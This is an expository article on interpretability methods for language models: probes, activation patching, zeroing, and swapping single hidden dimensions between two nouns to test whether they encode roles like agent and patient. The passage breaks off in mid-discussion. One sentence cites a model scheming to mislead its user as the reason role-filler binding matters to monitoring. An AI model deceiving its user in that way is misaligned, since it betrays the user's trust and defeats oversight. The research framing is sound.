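# Swapping single dimensions between tokens to test whether neurons carry a syntactic or relational property

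## What it means to say that a neuron carries a grammatical property

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words that could fill a gap in a text, usually the gap at the end. It learns grammar through training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the predictions are good, without anyone writing grammatical rules into it. A trained model will usually continue "the keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Its internal arithmetic must somehow represent that "keys" is plural and that the verb goes with "keys". Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such networks and try to find where this information is represented.

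Researchers in that field often claim that particular numbers inside the model, which many papers call neurons, encode a grammatical property such as "is the subject of the verb". One way to test this is a dimension swap, which exchanges those numbers between two words of the same sentence to see whether the model then treats each word as though it had the other's role. Judging the test requires some idea of what the numbers are, what kind of property they are said to encode, and what researchers mean by "encode".

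### Tokens, layers and the two kinds of neuron

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. A token's list at a given layer is its hidden vector (or contextual embedding), and each slot in the list is a dimension. BERT, the Google model used in much of the older work, has 12 layers, and its hidden vectors have 768 dimensions. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a figure of 4,096 dimensions for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta.

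Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from the vectors of other tokens (in most current models, only earlier ones), so the choice of "are" can depend on a noun several words back. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the existing vector, and the running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each item in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities.

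"Neuron" has two meanings in this literature. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022), it means a dimension, one of the 768 numbers in BERT's vector. Other papers use it for a unit inside the feed-forward block, more clearly called an MLP neuron. In that block, the model computes a longer list of intermediate values and puts each through a nonlinear function before adding the result back to the residual stream. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) counts 14,336 MLP neurons per layer in a 32-layer model, or 458,752 in all. It identifies 5,228 of them (1.1%) as tied to grammatical categories, and reports that disabling these changed the part of speech of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases on average. This finding does not carry over to dimensions of the residual stream, where many layers write to the same dimension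 and several properties may share it (superposition).

### Properties, roles and relations

Grammatical properties differ in how much of the sentence they involve. "Keys" is plural in any sentence, but whether "doctor" is a subject depends on the context. It is the subject in "the doctor thanked the nurse" and the object in "the nurse thanked the doctor". Being the subject of a particular verb is a relation between two tokens. In "the nurse that the doctor thanked left", both nouns are subjects, the nurse of "left" and the doctor of "thanked". Marking each noun only as a subject would not show which verb it belongs to.

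Linguists also distinguish the agent, who performs an action, from the patient, to whom it happens. These roles stay the same when a sentence becomes passive, although the subject and object swap. A role is a slot in a structure, and the word that occupies it is the filler. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) give an example of why the pairing of roles with fillers matters to anyone monitoring a model. A model scheming to mislead its user and a user scheming to mislead the model involve exactly the same concepts, and the two situations differ only in which filler has which role.

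Older work suggested that relations are encoded in pairs of vectors. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) trained a classifier to name the type of the smallest phrase containing two given words, such as a noun phrase or a clause. The classifier was right 84.4% of the time when given both words' vectors from the model RoBERTa, 66.5% with only the left word's vector, and 40.8% with only the right word's. The structural probe of Hewitt and Manning, which *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) takes as its starting point, also uses pairs of vectors. It finds a subspace in which the distance between two words' vectors matches the distance between the words in the sentence's syntax tree. So it is a strong claim that a dimension at one token encodes "subject of this verb", because that dimension would have to hold something that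 identifies the verb.

### Probing, and the search for a few dimensions

The classifiers in these studies are probes. To build one for grammatical number, a researcher collects the hidden vectors of many nouns, labels each singular or plural, and fits a simple formula such as

p(plural | h) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden vector, w and b are fitted weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself stays as it was. If the probe does well on new examples, the property is decodable from the vector.

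By this standard, every layer of the 25 models probed in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) carries inflectional features such as plural and past tense, which the probes read with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 in English. However, a probe may reach high accuracy by memorising which words carry which label. The standard check is to train an identical probe on a control task, in which each word form has a random label, and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. The difference, known as selectivity, was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection. For a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), it was close to zero, even in the early layers where raw accuracy was high.

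Probes for agent and patient roles transfer less well to new words than probes for inflection. Dawlah and colleagues trained probes to tell agent from patient using the residual stream at the last token of a sentence. When the probe had already seen the same pair of nouns, such as doctor and nurse, it scored between 0.975 and 0.989 across three models. It scored 0.283 on new noun pairs, where guessing gives 0.5. They attribute this below-chance score to the probing setup, but the near-perfect score is still not evidence of a general "agent" marker. Probes at the noun's own token did transfer to new pairs, but weakly, scoring 0.594 to 0.644.

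An ordinary probe uses every dimension at once, so it cannot tell a researcher which ones matter. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, turned that into a problem of its own. Let D = {1, …, d} be the set of all dimensions, C a subset of it, and h_C the part of the hidden vector that remains when only the dimensions in C are kept. The task is to find

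C* = argmax Σₙ log p(πₙ | h_C,ₙ), over all C ⊆ D with |C| ≤ k,

where πₙ is the true value of the property for the n-th held-out word. In plain terms: with a budget of k dimensions, choose those from which a probe predicts the property best.

Choosing the best subset of dimensions is NP-hard in general, and BERT's 768 dimensions have 2^768 subsets, so trying them all is infeasible. A greedy search picks the best single dimension, then repeatedly adds the one that helps most alongside those already chosen. If each candidate needs a new probe, choosing 50 dimensions this way still takes about 38,000 probes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this by using a probe that needs fitting only once. For each value of the property (past, present), they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the vectors of the words with that value. Removing the other dimensions' entries from the mean, and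 their rows and columns from the covariance matrix, gives the distribution over any subset. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of "past" from the remaining dimensions.

They ran this on the last layer of multilingual BERT in 36 languages. On average, about 35 of the 768 dimensions held a reasonable amount of the information, and further dimensions added little. About 10 were enough for fastText, an older system that gives each word one vector regardless of context. Two BERT dimensions largely separated English past tense from present tense.

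Stańczak and colleagues later replaced the normal distributions, which fit some dimensions badly, with a classifier trained on randomly drawn subsets. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, used that classifier on 43 languages. They found that two languages share on average about 20% of their 50 most informative dimensions for a given property, compared with about 6.5% if the dimensions were chosen at random from 768. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) applied the method to BLOOM, a family of text-generating models, in sizes with 1,024 to 2,048 dimensions. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, chose dimensions from all layers together and found that about 10 of them, 0.01% of the total, are enough for a working probe of whether a sentence is grammatical.

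A small subset of neurons that suffices for a probe may be one of very many, so its success doesn't show that the property is confined to those neurons. Wang and colleagues found that random subsets also did fairly well, although the gap between random and selected subsets widened as the subsets shrank. The result was starker in earlier work by Arps and colleagues, on a task about where phrases begin and end. There, 20 to 30% of the neurons matched the full set, and it made little difference whether they were top-ranked, bottom-ranked or chosen at random.

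### Encoded information and used information

A deeper problem with all of these results is that a probe is a separate model trained by the researcher, and its success doesn't show whether the language model itself uses the same values. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) calls an encoding functional if the language model relies on it for its predictions and spurious if only the probe does. Information must be extractable for the model to use it, since later layers cannot use what the vector lacks, but being extractable doesn't guarantee that it is used. A dimension might track plurality only because it tracks a final "s" in the spelling, or it might hold the right information at a position that no later layer reads.

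Recent evidence suggests that the gap is wide. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared how well probes recover syntax trees from 32 models with how well the same models choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. Across the whole benchmark, probe accuracy did not predict behaviour. On four hard sets of sentence pairs, they also checked whether the probe found the relevant link, such as the one from subject to verb. On three of the four, for most models, the probe's success on a sentence coincided with the model's success only 40 to 60% of the time. Some of that mismatch would occur even with a perfect probe, which would agree only half the time with a model that fails half the items. The study also made no interventions.

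*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar split for cause and effect. It compares a probe for which of two events causes the other with the model's yes-or-no answer in the same run, and finds that models can encode the direction of causation without expressing it in their answers. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) gives another warning, this time about attention heads. It studies four heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that link verbs to their subjects. The authors forced all four to attend to a distracting noun instead, and GPT-2 still favoured the continuation that fitted the real subject 95.3% of the time. They call the evidence for a causal role mixed, because a measure based on the whole distribution of next words gave marginal support for such a role.

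The natural remedy is to interfere with the model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the removal test of Elazar and colleagues (2021), which deletes the direction a probe uses from the hidden vectors and measures how much the model's performance suffers. Lasri and colleagues ran such a test on BERT with sentences like "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", blanking out the verb and having the model choose between "goes" and "go". They found that BERT relied on linear encodings of number, with separate encodings for nouns and verbs. Number information passed from the noun to its verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other tokens. Yet a probe could read number from the noun's vector with nearly perfect accuracy in every layer, including the upper layers, where the information had already reached the verb's position.

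### The interchange intervention

Removing part of a model's state can hurt performance for many reasons, so a drop in performance does not show that the removed part represented "plural". Replacing one value with another lets us test a more specific prediction. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, does this by overwriting part of the model's state on one input (the base) with the corresponding part of its state on another input (the source).

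Take "The boy" as the base and "The boys" as the source, and suppose that a set C of dimensions at layer 10 is said to encode number. The researcher runs the model on the source and records the values of C at "boys". Next comes the base. At layer 10 the researcher overwrites the values of C at "boy" with the recorded ones, leaves every other dimension alone, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The output score s might be the logit of "goes" minus the logit of "go". Then

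effect of C = s(base with C replaced) − s(base).

If C carries grammatical number and the model uses it, the score should fall, ideally by as much as when the researcher replaces the whole vector. A dimension swap exchanges values between two tokens of the same sentence within a single run.

The score has to come from the model's own output. Li and Subramani, for instance, pushed hidden vectors from one inflection towards another with great success, but they measured success by whether their probe's classification changed. This confirms which directions the probe uses, but doesn't show what the model would have written.

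If these dimensions encode a property, changing them should change the behaviour that depends on the property and nothing else. The first part of this prediction resembles a criterion that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 and that *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, that a system represents a property only if it uses the information to perform its task. Harding also required that the state could in principle misrepresent the property. An interchange deliberately causes such a misrepresentation by giving a singular noun a plural's values. The model should then make matching errors, such as writing "go" for "goes" and later perhaps "they" for "he", because pronouns also depend on number.

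The second part, that nothing else changes, is harder to check because there is no limit to what else could change. After the edit, the model should still be writing about a boy, in the same tense and in fluent English, but a researcher can test only a sample of such properties. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lists selectivity, along with effectiveness and faithfulness, among the questions that interventions on hidden vectors still raise. Without this second part, though, the test is too easy to pass. Copying all 4,096 dimensions of "girls" onto "boy" will very likely make the verb plural, but the sentence will then be about girls.

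## How a dimension is swapped between two tokens

A dimension swap exchanges one dimension's values between two suitable tokens in the same sentence, so unlike an interchange between two inputs, it needs only one sentence.

### The procedure

Suppose someone claims that dimension d at layer L marks the noun that performs the action. To test this on one sentence, a researcher would take these steps:

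1. Choose a sentence whose two nouns differ in the property, such as "The nurse thanked the pilot", and add a question whose answer depends on it, such as "The one who did the thanking was the".
2. Run the model on the whole text and record the score s, here the logit of "nurse" minus the logit of "pilot".
3. Run the model again, stop after layer L, and read the value of dimension d at both nouns. Call their positions i and j, and the two values h(i,d) and h(j,d).
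4. Exchange the values and leave every other number alone:

   h′(i,d) = h(j,d) and h′(j,d) = h(i,d).

5. Run the remaining layers, record the new score s′, and compute the effect, s′ − s.

If s was positive and s′ is negative, the model now names the pilot.

Apart from the property being tested, the two nouns should differ as little as possible. If one is singular and the other plural, swapping a dimension that carries number could also change the answer. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) uses a filter that would work here, although the paper swaps words in the text rather than values in the model. The filter keeps only verbs whose subject and object are both full nouns, agree in number and are not part of a compound.

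The model must also rely on the property to answer the question. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, divided BERT models into the layers before and after an edit, as above, and used sentences with two readings. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", the answer to "Who had the telescope?" depends on the parse. They used gradient descent to adjust the hidden vectors until a probe decoded the parse they wanted. The results suggested that a BERT model trained to fill in blanks uses syntax in its predictions, but that a version fine-tuned to answer questions does not. So a swap that changes nothing may only mean that the model doesn't use the property to answer that question.

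It also helps to use prompts that the model already answers correctly. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, kept only the prompts that Google's Gemma-3-4B-it answered correctly. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) also required the correct answer's logit to be at least one higher than its rival's.

The edit takes a few lines of code. With the *pyvene* library (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the user names a layer, a token position and a list of dimensions, and the software overwrites those values during the run. The source position can differ from the base position, so a researcher could build a swap by supplying the same sentence as the base and as two sources, with the positions crossed. Hand-written code has to read both values before it writes either. If it copies the pilot's value into the nurse's slot before reading the nurse's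 value, both tokens end up with the pilot's value.

### A worked example

The following numbers are constructed, for a model with only four dimensions. In "The nurse thanked the pilot", the hidden vectors at layer L are

nurse = (2.0, 0.1, 1.5, −0.3)
pilot = (−1.0, 0.2, −1.5, 0.4).

Suppose the later layers compute the score for "nurse" over "pilot" as the thanker by taking twice the difference in dimension 3. Before any edit,

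s = 2 × (1.5 − (−1.5)) = 6,

so the model names the nurse. After a swap of dimension 3,

s′ = 2 × (−1.5 − 1.5) = −6,

and the model names the pilot. The effect is −12.

Swapping dimension 1 leaves the score at 6. The two nouns differ by 3.0 in both dimension 1 and dimension 3, but the later layers don't use dimension 1 for this question. Dimension 1 might hold something about the words themselves. A large gap between two tokens in a dimension is therefore no evidence that the model uses the gap.

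A swap can only detect a dimension whose values differ enough between the two tokens. The values in dimension 2 are 0.1 and 0.2, so exchanging them would hardly change the score even if the later layers relied heavily on that dimension.

### Other ways to change the same dimension

Researchers have several alternatives to the two-way swap, which the table compares using the same toy model. Suppose that dimension 3 is −1.3 at "nurse" and 1.3 at "pilot" in the mirrored sentence "The pilot thanked the nurse", and that it averages 1.2 for agents and −1.2 for patients over many sentences.

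| Edit to dimension 3 | Value at "nurse" | Value at "pilot" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | −1.5 | 6 |
| Two-way swap | −1.5 | 1.5 | −6 |
| One-way copy from "pilot" to "nurse" | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Each noun's value from the mirrored sentence | −1.3 | 1.3 | −5.2 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both shifted by the difference of class means | −0.9 | 0.9 | −3.6 |

The one-way copy leaves the sentence with two patients and no agent. A score of zero is then hard to interpret, because the score would also be zero if the edit had simply destroyed the information. One-way copies do have uses. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) copies a whole hidden vector from one position to another in the same text, at most 40 tokens away, to compare the effect of copying from layers before the model settles on its top prediction with that of copying from later layers.

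Taking values from a second sentence has an advantage over swapping because the word stays the same. The nurse as agent receives the value of the nurse as patient, whereas a swap gives the nurse the pilot's value for dimension 3, which may reflect more than the pilot's role. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes a test of this kind that sets a single neuron to the value it would have had with a different subject, and measures how the model's preference between verb forms changes.

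The drawback is that the tokens of the two sentences have to align. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that such pairs usually share all but a few tokens, and that for some tasks they may be hard or impossible to construct.

Setting a value to zero can remove information, but it doesn't push the model toward the opposite answer. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) test for both effects. They find a few directions in BERT's hidden vectors that separate singular from plural subjects, and subtract α times the part of the vector that lies along them. This part becomes zero when α = 1 and changes sign when α = 2. If BERT's accuracy in choosing between "is" and "are" falls to about 50%, they conclude only that the edit erased number. To conclude that the edited vector encodes the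 opposite number, they require accuracy to fall to about 0%. The same standard suits a dimension swap, which should reverse the model's answer rather than only weaken it.

Yavuz compared copying neuron values with zeroing them on two-step riddles, such as one whose intermediate answer is "Simba" and whose final answer is "Scar". Copying the values of 12 MLP neurons from the question about the first step raised the intermediate answer's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the final answer's by 3.7. Zeroing a separately chosen set of 12 neurons raised the intermediate answer's logit less, by 2.7, and lowered the final answer's more, by 5.4.

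The last method in the table uses averages over many words. To change a word's property value from z to z′, the researcher subtracts the class mean for z and adds the class mean for z′, in the chosen dimensions only. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) applied a similar method to an older kind of translation network. They overwrote a neuron with a constant computed from the two means. Editing one neuron changed the translation from past to present tense in 67% of cases, and from present to past in 49%. With five neurons, the best success rate was 37% for number and 21% for gender.

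Zahedi and colleagues use "swap" differently, to mean an edit at a single token that removes the part of the vector pointing towards an old word and adds a part pointing towards a new one.

### Zeroing compared with shifting

The choice among these edits can determine the result. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared zeroing with shifting on the same dimensions of multilingual BERT. They ranked its 768 dimensions by how far the class means differed, edited the top-ranked ones in every word that had the property, and had the model predict those words again. They counted all errors and, separately, errors in which the model kept the word's dictionary form and changed only the property, as when "makes" becomes "made".

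For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting 50 dimensions produced errors in 49% of predictions. In 37% of all predictions, the model kept the dictionary form and changed only the gender. Zeroing the same 50 dimensions produced errors in 1% of predictions, none of the intended kind. In most of their settings, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 dimensions at layer 2 with no effect on the output. Zeroing 600 to 700 produced many errors, but most were nonsensical punctuation.

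A researcher who had only tried zeroing would have concluded that those 50 dimensions had almost nothing to do with gender. One likely reason zeroing had so little effect is that the other 718 dimensions still carried enough information about gender for the model to recover it. Shifting the 50 dimensions instead gives them values that conflict with the information in the other 718.

The comparison isn't quite even. Antverg and Belinkov multiplied the difference of class means by up to 8 for the highest-ranked dimension, and by smaller factors for lower-ranked ones. They chose 8 after trying values from 1 to 12. Zeroing changes a value only by its own size, so some of the gap may come from the size of the change. Size alone would not explain why three quarters of the errors changed the gender and kept the word.

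Zeroing can also mislead in the other direction. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten two-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected MLP neurons at the last token cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones did almost nothing. By the usual standard, the selected neurons matter for the answer, but replacing their values with values from other capital questions barely changed the lead. Their values were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53, and typically differed from their average by only 0.12. The model depended on a roughly fixed signal from these neurons, but there was no sign that they held information about a particular capital, such as Paris. Swapping two such values between tokens would also change nothing, which is the correct result when testing whether neurons encode which noun has which role.

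How unusual a zero activation is depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) repeats its zeroing experiments with the mean in place of zero. In five models, where the mean activations were already close to zero, the drops in grammatical accuracy from the two edits correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the means were often further from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

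Li and Janson distinguish between replacements that hurt a model by deleting information about the input and those that hurt it by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. To isolate the effect of deletion, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. In GPT-2, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the best constant for the median attention head or MLP block did 11.1% of the damage that zeroing did. They attribute the rest to spoofing. A dimension swap is deliberate spoofing, so its effect measures how much the false values change the model's output, not how much information the dimension holds. Like other edits of this kind, a swap can also produce a vector unlike any the model has processed, which is a separate problem.

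### Choosing the layer

Before the first attention layer, a token's vector encodes the token and perhaps its position. It can't encode who thanked whom, because that information comes from other tokens through attention. Swapping a dimension at this depth would exchange part of the information that identifies each word.

In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at "nurse" in "The nurse thanked the pilot" cannot reflect "thanked" at any layer, because the verb comes later. The vector is the same in "The nurse that the pilot thanked left", where the pilot is the agent. At most, it can mark the noun as a likely subject. To test "agent of this verb" in such a model, a researcher has to swap values at tokens after the verb, for example at a second mention of each noun. BERT doesn't have this restriction because it reads in both directions.

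A swap can also fail because it is made at too late a layer. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers, a prompt that asks for the capital of Russia. They then overwrote the whole vector at "Russia" with the vector from the same prompt about Japan. When they did this at any layer up to 21, the model answered "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, it answered "Moscow", because information about the country had already moved to later tokens. Swapping a single dimension at "Russia" in those layers won't change the answer either, since replacing all 2,560 didn't.

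*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports a similar handover in small models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Patching a token in the model's written reasoning stops having an effect in the later layers, at about the depth where patching the answer tokens begins to have one.

Hao and Linzen traced such a move through the 12 layers of BERT for grammatical number. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the verb should be singular. Reversing the number encoding at the subject's token brought accuracy on sentences like this one close to zero at every layer from 0 to 6. At layer 8, the same edit only lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 57.5% over all their test sentences, while editing every token lowered it to 15.4%. By layer 12, the edit was effective at the verb's own position, where it cut accuracy to 7.6%.

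The results also depended on the sentence. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Editing the subject of this sentence had no effect even in the early layers, and neither did editing the subject and "admires" together. A sentence used for a dimension swap should therefore express the relation only once.

A probe is a poor guide to the right layer and position. Wu and colleagues looked for gender in the open model Pythia-6.9B with sentences like "Sarah walked because she". A linear probe was 100% accurate at almost every layer and token, but an intervention trained to change the pronoun worked at far fewer of them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses a rule of thumb for GPT-2 XL, editing neurons in layers 1 to 24 at the word itself and neurons in later layers at the last token of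 the text. It is safer to choose the layers by measurement. Before testing any single dimension, a researcher can replace the noun's whole vector at each layer with its vector from a mirrored sentence, and keep the layers at which the answer changes.

### Words that span several tokens

The procedure assumes one vector per noun, but models split many words into pieces. "Anaesthetist" may take up three or four positions, while "nurse" takes up only one. The simplest remedy is to avoid words that get split, as Zahedi and colleagues did. This limits the test to common words, so its results may not hold for rarer ones.

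Antverg and Belinkov represented each split word by the average of its pieces' vectors. That works for ranking dimensions, but the model doesn't store this average anywhere, so an edit needs a rule for changing the pieces' own vectors, such as adding the same shift to each. For a swap in a left-to-right model, the last piece is the natural choice, because its vector is the first that can depend on the whole word.

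Information about a single-token word may be spread across more than one token. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that the token immediately after a name also encoded which facts belonged to that name, and they included that token in all their edits. A swap limited to the noun itself could miss some of the information it is meant to exchange.

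### The nearest published experiments

No published study appears to exchange single dimensions between two positions in one text. Feng and Steinhardt came closest, shifting whole vectors in opposite directions at two positions. Each of their texts placed two people in the capitals of two countries, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and ended with a question about where one of them lives. They subtracted the vector at the first country from the vector at the second and averaged this difference over many such texts. They then added the average to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand".

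The model, a LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters, then treated Alice as living in Thailand and Bob as living in France. Its accuracy on the original facts fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second. Making the corresponding edit at the two names had almost the same effect. Making both edits at once restored accuracy to 0.97 and 0.99, as expected if each edit swaps which person is paired with which country. Shifts by random vectors left accuracy at 0.97 or above.

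This is good evidence that opposite edits at two tokens can exchange a relation without changing the words. It does not show how many dimensions the exchange needs, because each shift used all of them. Feng and Steinhardt also made the test easier than a swap at one layer. They edited the chosen tokens at every layer and froze the other context tokens at their original values, so that no token in between could pass on a mixture of old and new values.

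Two recent studies change roles in other ways. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a one-sided version of the shift that edits only the question token, so that the model looks up the other pair. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fitted an equation that builds a model's hidden vectors from fillers and roles, and used it to compute their edits. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever", and the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Their role vectors can spread over any number of dimensions, so this result also does not show whether swapping a few individual dimensions would be enough.

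## What a swap can show about a relation

Suppose swapping one dimension between the nouns in "The nurse thanked the pilot" makes a model say that the pilot did the thanking. If the dimension carries the role and not the word, the model should also say that the nurse was thanked, and it should still name the nurse when asked which of the two works in a hospital.

The reversed answer alone doesn't show this, because exchanging the words would also reverse the answer. To simplify, let each noun's vector be the sum of a word part, w, and a role part, r.

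| Parts exchanged | At the first noun | At the second noun | Who did the thanking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | w(nurse) + r(agent) | w(pilot) + r(patient) | nurse |
| Roles | w(nurse) + r(patient) | w(pilot) + r(agent) | pilot |
| Words | w(pilot) + r(agent) | w(nurse) + r(patient) | pilot |
| Both | w(pilot) + r(patient) | w(nurse) + r(agent) | nurse |

Asking who comes first in the sentence would help show whether the swap exchanged the roles or the words themselves. The answer should stay "nurse" if the swap exchanged only the roles, and change to "pilot" if it exchanged the words.

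A whole-vector swap between the two nouns exchanges both parts, so it should not change the answer. Replacing both vectors with those from the mirrored sentence is therefore a better reference for a role swap. Feng and Steinhardt tried something similar to the whole-vector swap on their texts about people and countries. They changed only the position information, so that the vectors of the two names switched positions. The model's preferences among the answers hardly changed. When the countries' vectors switched positions, the preferences shifted slightly towards whichever country came later.

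A swap could also reverse the answer by making "pilot" more likely regardless of the sentence. Suppose the log-odds of "nurse" over "pilot" are 4 in the original sentence and −4 in "The pilot thanked the nurse". An exchange of roles should turn these into −4 and 4, whereas a general push of 8 towards "pilot" would give −4 and −12. Both give −4 in the original sentence, so testing that sentence alone can't distinguish them. Dawlah and colleagues score an edit by how far it closes the gap between a word's log-odds as agent and its log-odds as patient, so an equal push in both sentences does not affect the score.

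### Sentences that separate the rival readings

The two nouns also differ in grammatical function (subject and object), order of mention and token position. Swapping a dimension exchanges whichever of these it carries. Exchanging any of them might reverse the answer, since a model could work out the agent from noun order and verb form.

Taking the new values from a second sentence that differs from the first in as few properties as possible can separate these readings. The table gives the predicted answer to "who did the thanking?" for a dimension that carries a single property, assuming the model uses it. "By word" means "nurse" receives the value that "nurse" had in the other sentence. "By order" means the first noun receives the value that the first noun had in the other sentence.

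| Where the new values come from | Agent | Subject | Word | Order of mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap within "The nurse thanked the pilot" | pilot | pilot | pilot | pilot |
| "The nurse was thanked by the pilot", by word | pilot | nurse | nurse | nurse |
| "The pilot thanked the nurse", by order | nurse | nurse | pilot | nurse |
| "It was the pilot that the nurse thanked", by word | nurse | nurse | nurse | pilot |
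| "The pilot was thanked by the nurse", by word | nurse | pilot | nurse | pilot |

The plain swap gives the same result under every reading. With the other four sentences, each column has its own pattern.

To control for token position, researchers can instead lengthen the text before the first noun. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, put filler such as "I will find out that" at the start, which moves every noun to a later token and keeps their order. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran a similar test on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". When they copied in the outputs of four important attention heads from texts with longer openings, the logit for "Mary" exceeded that for "John" by 3.57, compared with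 3.56 before, so those outputs do not seem to depend on absolute position.

The same experiments show that GPT-2 finds the receiver largely by ruling out the name that occurs twice. This could confound a test of roles, because the model can do it without tracking who gave anything. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary", the model preferred "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they added another "John" instead, it preferred "John" in 0.4%. A prompt for a dimension swap should therefore mention both nouns equally often.

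Animacy is another rival explanation, because people are more often agents than things are. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* trains a probe at each layer to tell subjects from objects, then tests ordinary sentences like "The chef chopped the onion" separately from odd ones like "The onion chopped the chef". Accuracy on the ordinary sentences is high even in the early layers. On the odd ones, the early-layer probes follow the word's typical role, and the correct role becomes readable only in later layers. Ordinary sentences are so common that average accuracy over both kinds is high at every layer, which hides this difference. Scrambling the words locally, so that none moves more than two places, brings accuracy on the odd sentences close to chance, which suggests that the probe does not rely on a word's approximate position. For a swap, the simplest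 way to control for animacy is to use two people who are equally likely to do the thanking.

A decoy, such as the baker in "The nurse thanked the pilot while the baker slept", helps to distinguish a model that has reversed the roles from one that has lost them. With only the nurse and the pilot to choose from, a model that has lost the roles will still name the pilot about half the time. With the baker in the sentence, it should sometimes name the baker. Scoring reversed sentences in pairs catches another kind of false success. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, tested models on whether one object is left or right of another, or above or below it. Two of the models scored 50% by nearly always answering "left" or "above", but 0% when they had to get both members of a reversed pair right.

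### What a left-to-right model can store at a noun

Some of these tests cannot work at the original nouns in a left-to-right model, because the vector at a noun can't reflect a verb that comes later. "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The nurse was thanked by the pilot" begin with the same two words, so the vector at "nurse" is the same in both, and copying it from one to the other changes nothing.

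The vector at "pilot" can depend on the verb, so a swap between the two nouns is lopsided. It exchanges something like "noun at the start of a clause" for something that may be as specific as "object of thanked". Swapping at a second mention of each noun avoids this, as in "Of the nurse and the pilot, the one who did the thanking was the". Half of the prompts should put the pilot first in this phrase, so that order in the question does not predict role.

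Song and colleagues found the pattern this predicts in three models that take images as well as text and in the text-only models inside them. Their prompts described a scene and then asked about two objects. When they reversed the roles in the question, patching the two objects' names there often restored the original answer. Patching the description almost never did, as expected, since its vectors were the same in both runs. When the objects had exchanged places in the scene instead, patching was effective at the description in the early layers, at the names in the question in the middle layers, and at the final token in the late layers.

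A model may not work out a relation until it reaches a question about it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B texts about seven boxes whose contents changed as objects were put in, removed or moved. At the last token of the question, probes could tell whether an object was in the box asked about with nearly 0.9 accuracy, where chance was about 0.5. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12. Probes on the earlier phrases also found no updated record of the boxes those phrases changed. The model seems to gather the relevant information at the end. If it handles "who thanked whom" the same way, the nouns may not carry any information about the relation that could be swapped.

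### A label or a relation to one verb

Even a swap that passes all of these tests on one-clause sentences shows no more than a label such as "agent". With only one verb, "agent" and "agent of thanked" pick out the same noun. A second clause separates them:

"The nurse thanked the pilot and the baker warned the clerk."

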